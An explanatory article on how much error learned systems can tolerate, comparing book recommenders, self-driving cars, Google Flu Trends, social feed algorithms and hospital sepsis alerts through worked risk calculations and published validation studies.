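# How much failure data-driven systems can be allowed: recommendations, self-driving cars and advanced AI

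## Why the same error rate can be harmless or deadly

A data-driven system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from a large collection of examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down. Such systems suggest books and films, transcribe speech, warn hospital staff about patients who may be getting worse, and drive taxis. They are right most of the time, but whether that is good enough depends on the use. Failure tolerance is how many failures, and of what kind, are acceptable in a particular use before people should stop using the system for it.

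The psychologist Gary Marcus, then head of a machine-learning company, compared recommendation engines with driverless cars in *Is Big Data Taking Us Closer to the Deeper Questions* (2016), a talk for the online magazine Edge. "If it recommends three books you like and the fourth is wrong, so what?" he said of a recommendation engine, whereas a driverless car needs to be almost 100 percent correct. At a seminar the following year, he said that about 80% accuracy was enough for advertising and recommendations but far too low for medical diagnosis or autonomous vehicles, according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017).

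Both remarks are about accuracy, which is only part of the difference between a book recommender and a self-driving car. A reader can ignore a bad suggestion. How accurate a car has to be depends heavily on what happens in the seconds after it makes a mistake.

### Where the errors come from

The model inside a learned system is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, millions or billions of them in a large neural network. To train a model to spot pedestrians, engineers collect pictures labeled with the right answers and run an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to reduce the loss function, a score of how wrong the model is on those pictures. The score rises when the model misses an object, mistakes it for something else or puts it in the wrong place. It hardly ever reaches zero, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the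 National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government. Even a score of zero would not guarantee that the model is right about new pictures. Statisticians have theorems that limit the error on new inputs, but these rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

Engineers then test the model on pictures they kept out of training. These usually come from the same pool as the training pictures, both because pictures with answers attached are expensive and because a score on a sample predicts later performance only if the later cases resemble the sample. A good test score therefore shows that the model can handle pictures like those it was trained on. Marcus's main complaint about machine learning was that people try a training set and a test set, find that the system seems to work, and have no formal proof that it will keep working elsewhere.

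Data-driven systems are weakest in situations that seldom or never occur in their training data. Marcus said the driverless cars of 2016 were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had trouble with snow, rain or anything unfamiliar. Getting Google's cars to recognise leaves had been one triumph of late 2015. He wondered how a car trained among relaxed Californian drivers would cope with New York, and how driverless cars would handle a parade. A person who has hardly ever met a parade sees a lot of people and waits, but software built to pick out individual pedestrians might fail to make sense of a crowd. Some of these examples are dated (Waymo's driverless fleet now has a crash record that researchers compare with that of human drivers), but situations that are rare in the training data still cause trouble.

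Unfamiliar inputs would matter less if a model clearly flagged them. The National Academies report that existing methods have difficulty determining whether the training data cover a new input well. One reason is that coverage is hard to define for camera images, since any two images differ greatly when compared pixel by pixel. A model's own confidence is not a reliable guide either. A classifier is typically least confident near the boundary between two categories, and engineers use distance from that boundary as a rough gauge of trust. But where there were no training examples, the boundary's position is an arbitrary result of the model's design, so an input can be far from the boundary and get a confident answer that the training data don't support.

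### What an error costs

An error rate by itself gives no idea of the harm. For that one also has to know how often the system acts, how many of its errors somebody or something puts right in time, and how bad the remaining ones are. The basic relation is a product:

**expected harm = number of decisions × chance of error × chance that the error is not corrected × severity**

The number of decisions is the exposure. The chance of error is a failure rate, or how often a system fails per unit of use. A failure rate is meaningless without its unit, because the same machine has very different rates per decision, per mile and per hour. A recoverable failure is one that the system, a person or an institution can correct before it does lasting harm, or put right afterwards. The third factor gets smaller as more of a system's failures are recoverable. Severity is how much harm a failure does, and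 in the product it is averaged over the errors that nobody corrected.

Marcus's bookseller makes one bad suggestion in four, so a million suggestions include 250,000 errors. Readers scroll past nearly all of them, and most of the others cost the price of a paperback. A car that errs once in 10,000 decisions has an error rate 2,500 times lower, and makes 100 errors in a million decisions. If the car runs somebody over because of one of those errors, it has done more harm than the bookseller could do in years.

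Safety engineers use a similar idea. The National Academies define safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, which covers both rare reactor meltdowns and common car crashes. Accuracy figures measure how often a system makes errors, which can differ by many orders of magnitude from how often it causes harm.

### Why a low average error is not enough

The product gives an average, and a system with a good average can still be unsafe. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney of IBM and Homa Alemzadeh of the University of Virginia explained why. They thought their field had no proper definition of safety, so they adopted one from engineering, where safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of unwanted outcomes that are severe enough to count as harmful.

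Risk here is the expected cost when the odds are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the odds themselves, due to a lack of knowledge that could in principle be gathered. A casino with honest dice faces risk, while a gambler who suspects the dice are loaded also faces uncertainty. The third element is harm, and an unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its effect on people is severe enough. Below that threshold it is a matter of quality. Varshney and Alemzadeh put misguided advertisements and overzealous spam filters there, because any serious consequence would be delayed and hypothetical. That classification is debatable, because in their own example a person sees an advertisement for a worse-paid job than others are shown, and such small losses add up across millions of people.

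Standard machine learning sets out to minimise one quantity, which statisticians also call risk:

R(h) = E[ L(h(X), Y) ]

Here h is the model, X an input, Y the right answer, L the loss for the gap between the model's answer and the right one, and E the average over all the cases that the system could meet, weighted by how likely they are. Nobody has all those cases. The training algorithm therefore minimises the average loss over the m examples at hand:

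R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [ L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(x_m), y_m) ]

Varshney and Alemzadeh give several reasons why this procedure does not ensure safety. The examples may come from different conditions than those the system will face, and engineers may be unable to find out how different. Even examples from the right conditions leave out unlikely cases, for which the model's output depends entirely on assumptions built into its design. One of their own projects was to predict which IBM employees would resign. Such a model has no relevant data for a case like an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and had no similar colleague in the data. The team sent cases like that to a person for inspection.

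An average error rate is also a reliable guide only over many cases. A company that serves billions of advertisements will get results very close to the average, but a patient under a surgical robot has a single operation, and its result may be far from the average. The loss function usually measures an abstract distance between the model's answer and the truth, not the harm an error would do. Unless engineers build in differences in harm, it may penalize mistaking a child for a shadow no more than the reverse error.

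Suppose two self-driving cars have the same average error, and each is right in 99.99% of its decisions. The first makes scattered mistakes in ordinary traffic, such as momentarily misreading something. The second makes no mistakes in ordinary traffic but is always wrong when it meets something its training data did not contain, which happens in one decision out of 10,000. A passenger would be better off in the first car, because a second look will correct most of its mistakes.

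Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that applications in which errors do serious harm also tend to involve more uncertainty, which partly explains Marcus's contrast. An online shop can train on billions of clicks, try out a change on live customers and measure the result, but no training set comes close to covering everything that can happen in front of a car. They offer this as a tendency across the applications they discuss and do not measure it, but it fits Marcus's example, since the bookshop's errors do little harm and the bookshop also knows its error rate.

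### A car that is right 99.99% of the time

Marcus later discussed driving in an interview for *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018). In O'Reilly's online edition, his chapter opens with his doubt that more data alone would make a system accurate enough to drive in Manhattan. It might reach 99.99%, he said, "but if you do the numbers on that, that's much worse than humans." The quotation doesn't include those numbers or specify what the percentage measures, so both have to come from another source.

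Suppose a car travels at 30 miles an hour and makes one decision a second, or 120 decisions a mile. At 99.99% accuracy, it errs once in 10,000 decisions, which is about once every 83 miles, or every two hours and 47 minutes. Suppose also that one error in a million ends in a death. This could happen if the car or someone else on the road corrects 9,999 of every 10,000 errors, and one in a hundred of the rest is fatal. The result is about one death per 83 million miles, or 1.2 per 100 million miles.

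The imaginary car's death rate is about the same as that of American drivers in 2024 and about 9% higher than their estimated rate for 2025. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2024 and an estimated 1.10 for 2025. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the first half has had a lower rate than the second in every year of NHTSA's table since 2014.

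Everything hangs on the share of errors that kill, as the same car shows when only that share changes:

| Errors that end in a death | Miles per death | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| every one | 83 | 1.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83,000 | 1,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8.3 million | 12 |
| 1 in 1 million | 83 million | 1.2 |
| 1 in 10 million | 830 million | 0.12 |

Every row uses the same accuracy figure. Marcus's claim is true of a car whose errors mostly go uncorrected, but on these assumptions it is false if fewer than about one error in 1.1 million is fatal.

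*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that human drivers make one fatal decision in 10 billion, assuming 100 decisions a mile and one death per 100 million miles. It compared this with a success rate of about 99.997% for text-generation models at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and concluded that human drivers were around five orders of magnitude more reliable than a very good deep learning model. The numbers are rough estimates, but alyssavance was confident that any other way of counting would still leave humans far ahead.

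A commenter named ArthurB replied under the post that drivers make a great many decisions, "most of which can easily be corrected, if wrong, by another decision." This seems right, and it makes the comparison unfair. One in 10 billion is the rate at which human decisions end in a death, while the figure for the text models is the rate at which they produce a bad output, whatever its consequences. A fair comparison would need the rate at which human drivers make any error, and nobody in the discussion had a good figure for that. Another commenter recalled reading, without giving a source, that pilots make an error about every six minutes. At one decision a second, that would be 99.7% accuracy, or about thirty times as many errors as the imaginary car makes. Even without that figure, probably few people could drive in a city for nearly three hours, the time in which the imaginary car makes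 one error, without once drifting, braking late or missing a sign.

The design of roads and vehicles also keeps some drivers' mistakes from causing crashes. Commenters pointed to a century of work on both, and to a test in which people steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more, because a joystick makes it easy to give an extreme input by accident. Engineers designed roads and vehicles around the mistakes people make, but software makes different ones. Road features that protect a tired driver who drifts out of lane may do nothing for a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag. A machine that makes errors as often as people do therefore won't necessarily recover from them as often.

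The reply also assumes that errors are independent from one second to the next. If they were, three in a row would begin only about once in 8 billion miles. In a rare situation they are not, because a second later the same model gets almost the same picture from the camera and will probably get it wrong again. Suppose that one error in 1,000 persists in this way. The car then makes one such error every 83,000 miles. To match the 2025 death rate of human drivers, no more than about one in 1,100 of these errors can cause a death, even if the car's other errors never hurt anybody. Whether 99.99% is good enough for Manhattan therefore depends far more on the persistent errors than on all the others.

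More training alone is unlikely to remove the group. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while standards for safety-critical software allow for failure rates below one in a billion. They give no unit for the second figure, so the exact ratio is unclear, but they consider the gap essentially impossible to close through statistical learning alone. They conclude that designers have to expect perception errors and build systems that act safely despite them. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe one way to do so, in which the model declines to answer and a person takes the case, as with the IBM employee. That works when there is time, but on a scale of milliseconds, they write, the only option is something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. For a car in traffic,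 the National Academies advise slowing down and leaving more room around whatever it cannot identify, which helps only if the software detects in time that it has met something new.

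## Recommendations and Google Flu Trends: errors that cost little

Unlike a driverless car, a recommender can rely on its users to spot its mistakes, so it is acceptable for Marcus's bookseller to be wrong about one book in four. Linden pointed out in *Embracing Noise*, a blog post for computer scientists, that recommender systems are not assumed to be perfect. People judge them only by how useful they are compared with the alternatives. For books, the alternative may be a bestseller list that suits the reader even less.

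It isn't always clear what counts as an error in a recommendation. Google's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for product designers, says that a recommender that is useful 60% of the time could be a success or a failure, depending on the user and the purpose. A new listener may not mind irrelevant songs from a music service, but after a year of marking favourites the same person may consider them mistakes. Some suggestions do hurt, as when a travel app offers "fun vacation activities" to somebody who has booked a trip to a funeral, but even then the user can close the app.

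### Learning by trial

Each suggestion also produces data. The company records a click as a success for that item with that kind of user, and scrolling past as a weak sign of failure, because the user may not have seen the item. Engineers retrain the model on these records, so a mistake that takes a second of the user's time gives the company a new training example almost for free.

The records only cover what the system showed, however. Suppose video A has had 10,000 showings and 500 clicks, a rate of 5%, while a new video B has had 20 showings and no clicks. A system that ranks videos by their clicks so far will never show B again. Yet even with a true rate of 8%, B would get no clicks in 20 showings about 19% of the time (0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19), and more data about A would never reveal the mistake.

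The remedy is exploration, which means showing some items because the system is unsure about them. One common rule ranks items by

**score = estimated click rate + bonus for uncertainty**

where the bonus shrinks as an item's showings accumulate. Say the rule gives B another 1,000 showings. If B's true rate is 2%, the company loses about 30 clicks compared with showing A, and then drops B. If the rate is 8%, the company gains about 30 clicks and goes on gaining three per hundred showings.

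Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how a system that doesn't explore can keep a wrong estimate of a user's interests. If it underrates a user's interest in some category, it seldom shows that category, so the user produces too little evidence to trigger an update. Their evidence comes from a short-video platform that explored by accident. The platform ran a campaign of short videos in which celebrities urged people to go to bed, and it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

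Luo and colleagues suggest that some users liked celebrity videos more than the system had estimated. When these users responded to the reminders, the system corrected its estimate and recommended more videos of that kind. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign caused the rise, but this explanation is less certain because it is inferred from changes in people's feeds and clicks.

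Exploration is safe on a video platform because 30 lost clicks injure nobody. A car that learned in the same way how much room a cyclist needs would have to try smaller gaps on real cyclists. Estimating the rate of an event with any precision also takes dozens of those events. A large platform can collect dozens of clicks in seconds, but dozens of collisions mean dozens of victims, many of whom never agreed to take part. Medical trials can also injure people, but the patients consent, earlier evidence suggests that the treatment is tolerable, and doctors can stop the trial. It helps that car developers can let software make mistakes in a simulator or on a closed track, but a simulator is least reliable for rare situations that nobody thought to include.

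### How Google estimated flu from searches

Google Flu Trends, a learned system that Google launched in 2008, estimated what share of visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, already published this figure using reports from a network of doctors, but one to two weeks late. Google could produce an estimate in about a day.

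The method appears in Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. The team took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and counted how often people in each of nine regions typed each one, week by week. They then tested every query separately to see how well its ups and downs matched 128 weeks of CDC figures, ranked the queries by their match across all nine regions, and tried adding the top ones together. The best fit on held-out data came from the top 45. The final model was a straight line:

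logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of searches that use one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share x is ln(x / (1 − x)), which converts a number between 0 and 1 into one that can take any real value. The team fitted β₀ and β₁, and ε is the remaining error. On 42 later weeks not used in the fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

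That is an impressive result, but the method had two weaknesses. One was that the team matched 50 million queries against only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). As Marcus and Davis noted in the New York Times article *Eight (No, Nine!) Problems With Big Data*, anyone who checks 100 unrelated pairs of variables can expect about five to look significantly correlated by chance. Ginsberg and colleagues guarded against this by favouring queries that matched in all nine regions. But all nine regions have winter at the same time, so a query that follows the season instead of the illness can match in all of them. Searches about high school basketball made the top 100, and "oscar nominations" came 81st. The final model left these out, but a search for a cold remedy can also follow the season and looks much less out of place.

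The other weakness was using correlation to judge the estimates. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so an estimate that is always exactly double the truth has a perfect correlation of 1.

### A missed pandemic and an exaggerated winter

In spring 2009 a new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Flu Trends' estimates with official surveillance and found that they had missed the first wave, picking up only about 3% of the illness above the normal level for the time of year.

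In Google's own, milder account, *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) concluded that the original model had performed well before and during the pandemic, although it underestimated the amount of illness. They reported a correlation of 0.91 for March to December 2009 as a whole, but only 0.29 for the first wave, which matters more for a system meant to give early warning. They suggested that people had searched less for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which made up nearly half of the model's search volume, and may use different words when they fall ill in summer.

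In September 2009 Google switched to a new model with about 160 queries, which it had fitted partly to the first months of the pandemic. This model did well that autumn and later failed in the opposite direction. The peaks that Olson and colleagues report for the whole country show both failures:

| Outbreak | Official peak, % of doctor visits | Flu Trends peak, % |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 (original model) | 2.7 | 1.5 |
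| Autumn 2009 (new model) | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Winter 2012–13 (new model) | 6.1 | 10.6 |

Google Flu Trends' estimate of the 2012–13 peak was 74% too high and three weeks late. In some weeks of that winter, its estimate was more than double the official figure. It had also overshot by more than 50% in 2011–12, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. A simple projection from the CDC's earlier reports would have reduced the error by about a third. Yet the weekly estimates for 2012–13 explained 90% of the variation in the official numbers, so anyone who looked only at correlation would have seen little wrong.

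The cause is uncertain. Press coverage of a bad flu season may have led healthy people to search for flu, a risk that Ginsberg and colleagues had foreseen in 2009, but that can hardly explain two years of overshooting. Changes to the search engine are a likelier cause. In 2011 Google began to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 it began to show possible diagnoses for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches even if flu itself had not increased, so Google's recommendations may have distorted the data that its flu model relied on.

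Google publicly admitted its 2012–13 error. *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* (Stefansen, 2014) said that the company had retrained the model only once a year and had not used CDC data during the season. The last version used CDC data during the season, but *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) found no marked improvement. In August 2015 Google stopped publishing estimates and announced in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* that it would pass its search data to the CDC and research groups at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. The company denied that it had lost confidence in the data's accuracy, according to MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down*.

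### Why the flu errors did little damage

The CDC never stopped collecting reports from doctors, so every national Flu Trends estimate could be checked against an official figure within a week or two. The doctors' reports showed the pandemic wave that the search-based estimates had missed. Google had presented the service from the start as a supplement to official surveillance. An official who saw an alarming estimate could wait for the CDC's number before moving vaccine or staff.

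The official figures exposed the error and could also have prevented most of it. Kandula and Shaman corrected each Flu Trends estimate with the CDC's and Google's numbers from the previous three weeks. This cut the average squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. They argue that Flu Trends has a worse reputation than it deserves, because critics compared it with final CDC figures that nobody had at the time and because 2012–13 was so unusual. The squared error that season was more than ten times that of any other season they studied. They have a point, since their corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's preliminary figures, but the correction only works where official figures exist.

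In the United States, Flu Trends estimates could be compared with official figures every week, yet they ran high for well over a year before the press reported it in February 2013. Google extended Flu Trends to 29 countries, and Stefansen wrote that it could be especially helpful in places with no official flu tracking. In such a place, the same overestimate could have gone on for years without anybody noticing.

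### When small errors add up

A recommender has no equivalent of the CDC to check it against, so it relies mainly on users to catch its mistakes. They can reject a suggestion they recognize as bad, but they can't notice a bad one that looks fine or a good one that never appeared. Google's design guide calls mistakes that neither the user nor the system detects "background errors" and warns that they can have significant consequences if they go unnoticed for long.

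Small losses add up across many users: if a feed wastes ten seconds a day for each of 100 million people, together they lose about 32 years every day. It is debatable whether that total can be compared with one person's death, since no one has lost enough to complain about. Errors are more worrying when they all push in the same direction, because then they don't cancel out, and more worrying still when they feed into the next round of training. Marcus and Davis give an example from translation. People used Google Translate to write Wikipedia articles in less common languages, and Google Translate then learned from Wikipedia, including the mistakes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) cites work in which small initial biases in a recommender grew into large imbalances as users and the algorithm adapted to each other. It also cautions that simulations of this process depend on their assumptions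 and that field studies tend to be short.

One of the better field studies is Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of the social network X to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed selects and reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user does not follow, while the chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts by time. The researchers registered the experiment in advance and ran it independently of X, and 4,965 people completed it.

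About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before. In this group, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Those who switched were also more likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively (40.9% compared with 33.4%). Party identification and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. Switching off the algorithm had no significant effect on any of these attitudes among people who had started with it.

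Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news media, and users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in the chronological feed. This would also explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. The explanation is plausible but indirect, because the experiment did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from the rest, and the results come from one platform in one country in 2023.

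It is also debatable whether any of this was an error. The algorithm was more engaging, and a shift of opinion in either direction is not in itself a harm. But if the explanation is right, turning the algorithm off does not undo the effect, so it is harder to recover from than a bad book suggestion. Users could not have reported the effect either. No agency publishes a weekly figure for what people would have believed with a different feed, so the researchers had to pay thousands of people to change their feeds.

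## Hospital sepsis alerts: errors that a clinician is expected to catch

Unlike a social feed, which affects its users directly, a hospital alert only advises a nurse or doctor, who looks at the patient and decides what to do. This person is supposed to reduce the chance that an error goes uncorrected, which is part of the formula for expected harm. Studies of sepsis alerts give some idea of how well that works.

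Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects an estimated 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million of them (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). Fluids and antibiotics help more the sooner they start, but sepsis looks different from patient to patient, so doctors can easily recognise it late. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

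In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The original version is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from a patient's record and converts the sum to a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

### The 2021 test of the original model

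In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the scores of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. These patients had 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of those hospitalisations.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the Epic model's AUROC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

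With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), even though it set off alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). It caught the other 843, about one for every eight hospitalisations with an alert, counting each hospitalisation once. Staff who responded to every alert would have had to evaluate 109 patients for each one who developed sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

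The two sets of results differ partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise about when sepsis begins.

The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could get a case right by picking up the doctor's suspicion, which doesn't help the doctor. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began, a figure Dutta and colleagues also cite. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive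 model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of computing one weighted sum, and each hospital system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

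Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on the same 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They set each system's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The new version did better everywhere, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its results still varied a lot from place to place:

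| Health system | AUROC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Alerts per case within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 69 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 60 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 24 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 43 |

Because sepsis is rare, most of the flagged patients did not have it, even at MetroHealth, where the model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis. Of every 1,000 MetroHealth patients in the analysis, about 18 had sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of them. It also flagged about 39 of the 982 who did not have sepsis.

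The figures also leave out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases, although some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

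In 2024, Dutta and colleagues ran the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing staff the scores, so the scores could not influence their decisions. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the model caught 82% of cases, with a median warning of 3.4 hours. It would have flagged about a fifth of all patients, and staff would have had to evaluate 8.7 patients per case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports similar results for 31,951 hospitalisations, with 62% of cases caught and about six false alerts for each true one.

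The revised model seems to depend less on doctors' suspicion. Its AUROC at Mass General Brigham stayed at about 0.89 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But it fell to 0.75 when they counted only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. Some of the model's accuracy may therefore still come from what doctors have already noticed.

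Press reports in 2026 still cited an AUROC of 0.65, which comes from the systematic review's pooling of earlier validations. Epic told TechTarget, a trade publication, that most of those validations were of first-generation models. The objection is reasonable, because the original model did much worse than its successor in the direct comparison.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

A false alarm takes up a nurse's time and sometimes leads to unnecessary tests or antibiotics, but the nurse can examine the patient and dismiss it. When the system misses a case of sepsis, the patient can die, and the error is harder for staff to correct because, without an alert, somebody has to notice the patient unprompted.

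Decision theory gives a rule for weighing the two errors. Let p be the probability that a patient has sepsis. Without an alert, the expected cost is p × C(miss). With an alert it is (1 − p) × C(false alarm), if a correct alert prevents all the harm. The alert is worthwhile when the first cost is larger than the second, which works out as

**p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]**

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 50), or about 2%. The hospital should then accept as many as 50 false alarms for each true one. An alert that is wrong seven times out of eight gives only seven false alarms for each true one, so it can easily be worth having.

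The factor of 50 is only an assumption, and whether a model passes also depends on what counts as one alert. The original model passes if each Michigan hospitalisation counts once, because about 12% of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis. It fails if staff respond to every alert and only sepsis within the next four hours counts, because just one alert in 109 (0.9%) meets that standard. By the same four-hour measure, the revised model passes at Emory and MetroHealth but fails at Michigan and Oregon, where staff would get more than 51 alerts per case. This measure is rather harsh, since it treats an alert five hours before sepsis as false.

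The rule also holds only if a correct alert changes what happens to the patient. The original model caught 843 sepsis cases at Michigan, but only 183 of those patients had not received timely antibiotics anyway. If staff acted on all 183, that would be one useful alert in every 38 flagged hospitalisations, or 2.6%, just above the 2% threshold. If they acted on fewer than about three-quarters of them, the alerts' drawbacks would outweigh their benefits.

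A hospital can't take p directly from the displayed score either. Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. They also calculated the revised model's net benefit at different probability thresholds and found a benefit only at low thresholds, where false alarms matter little compared with misses.

### Ignored alerts and misplaced trust

False alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because staff who have dismissed many of them may dismiss the next alert too. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalisation, the University of Michigan switched off the Epic alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) suggests that the new disease may have made the model less accurate, but adds that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

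Nurses do respond when alerts are few. Boussina and colleagues studied COMPOSER, a neural network that alerted nurses in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. Nurses received an average of 1.65 alerts each per month and closed only 5.9% without responding. In more than half of the responses, the nurse said they would notify a doctor immediately. One reason there were so few alerts is that COMPOSER labels a patient "indeterminate" if the case is too unlike its training data, much as the IBM resignation model passed unusual employees to a person. Its developers had earlier reported that this cut false alarms by 75%.

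Nurses, who were supposed to catch the software's errors, sometimes responded to a correct alert with "no infection suspected" about patients who turned out to have sepsis. For a typical 80-year-old man with sepsis, Boussina and colleagues' statistical model predicts antibiotics 14.5 hours after arrival if the nurse gave that answer, and 7.7 hours if the nurse promised to tell a doctor. The nurse's answer may not have caused all of the difference, since patients who looked sicker probably got both the call to a doctor and the antibiotics sooner.

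There is less evidence on the opposite mistake, in which clinicians trust a score that is wrong. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* (2026) reports on a separate Epic model for children. The model caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases among 166,943 emergency visits in New York, and only 3% of its alerts were right. Epic objected that the researchers had used different sepsis criteria from the model's. The researchers warned that such a tool could give "a false sense of security" and delay a doctor's evaluation when no alert appears. This is plausible, but they compared scores with diagnoses and did not observe whether doctors waited. Nurses and doctors on a ward also have reasons besides an alert to check on a patient, whereas the inattentive safety driver in the Uber crash had no similar reason to check the road while the car was driving itself.

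Misplaced trust could also distort the validations. The definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used in 2026 requires an order for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to order both for a patient who does not need them, the alert may count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but sepsis rates did not change after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. A patient whom both the model and the doctors missed, and who was never treated, does not count as a sepsis case. A human check is weakest for such patients, and the data cannot show how many there were.

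### Whether alerts save lives

The best evidence of benefit comes from SCREEN, a randomised trial at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert first ran silently on 45 wards, and every two months another five wards, in random order, began to receive it. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (Solomon, 2024) reports that, among the trial's 60,055 patients, fewer of those on wards with active alerts died in hospital within 90 days. The trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge each alert. There were also possible harms, which *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* lists as overuse of antibiotics, more kidney replacement therapy and more infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotic treatment.

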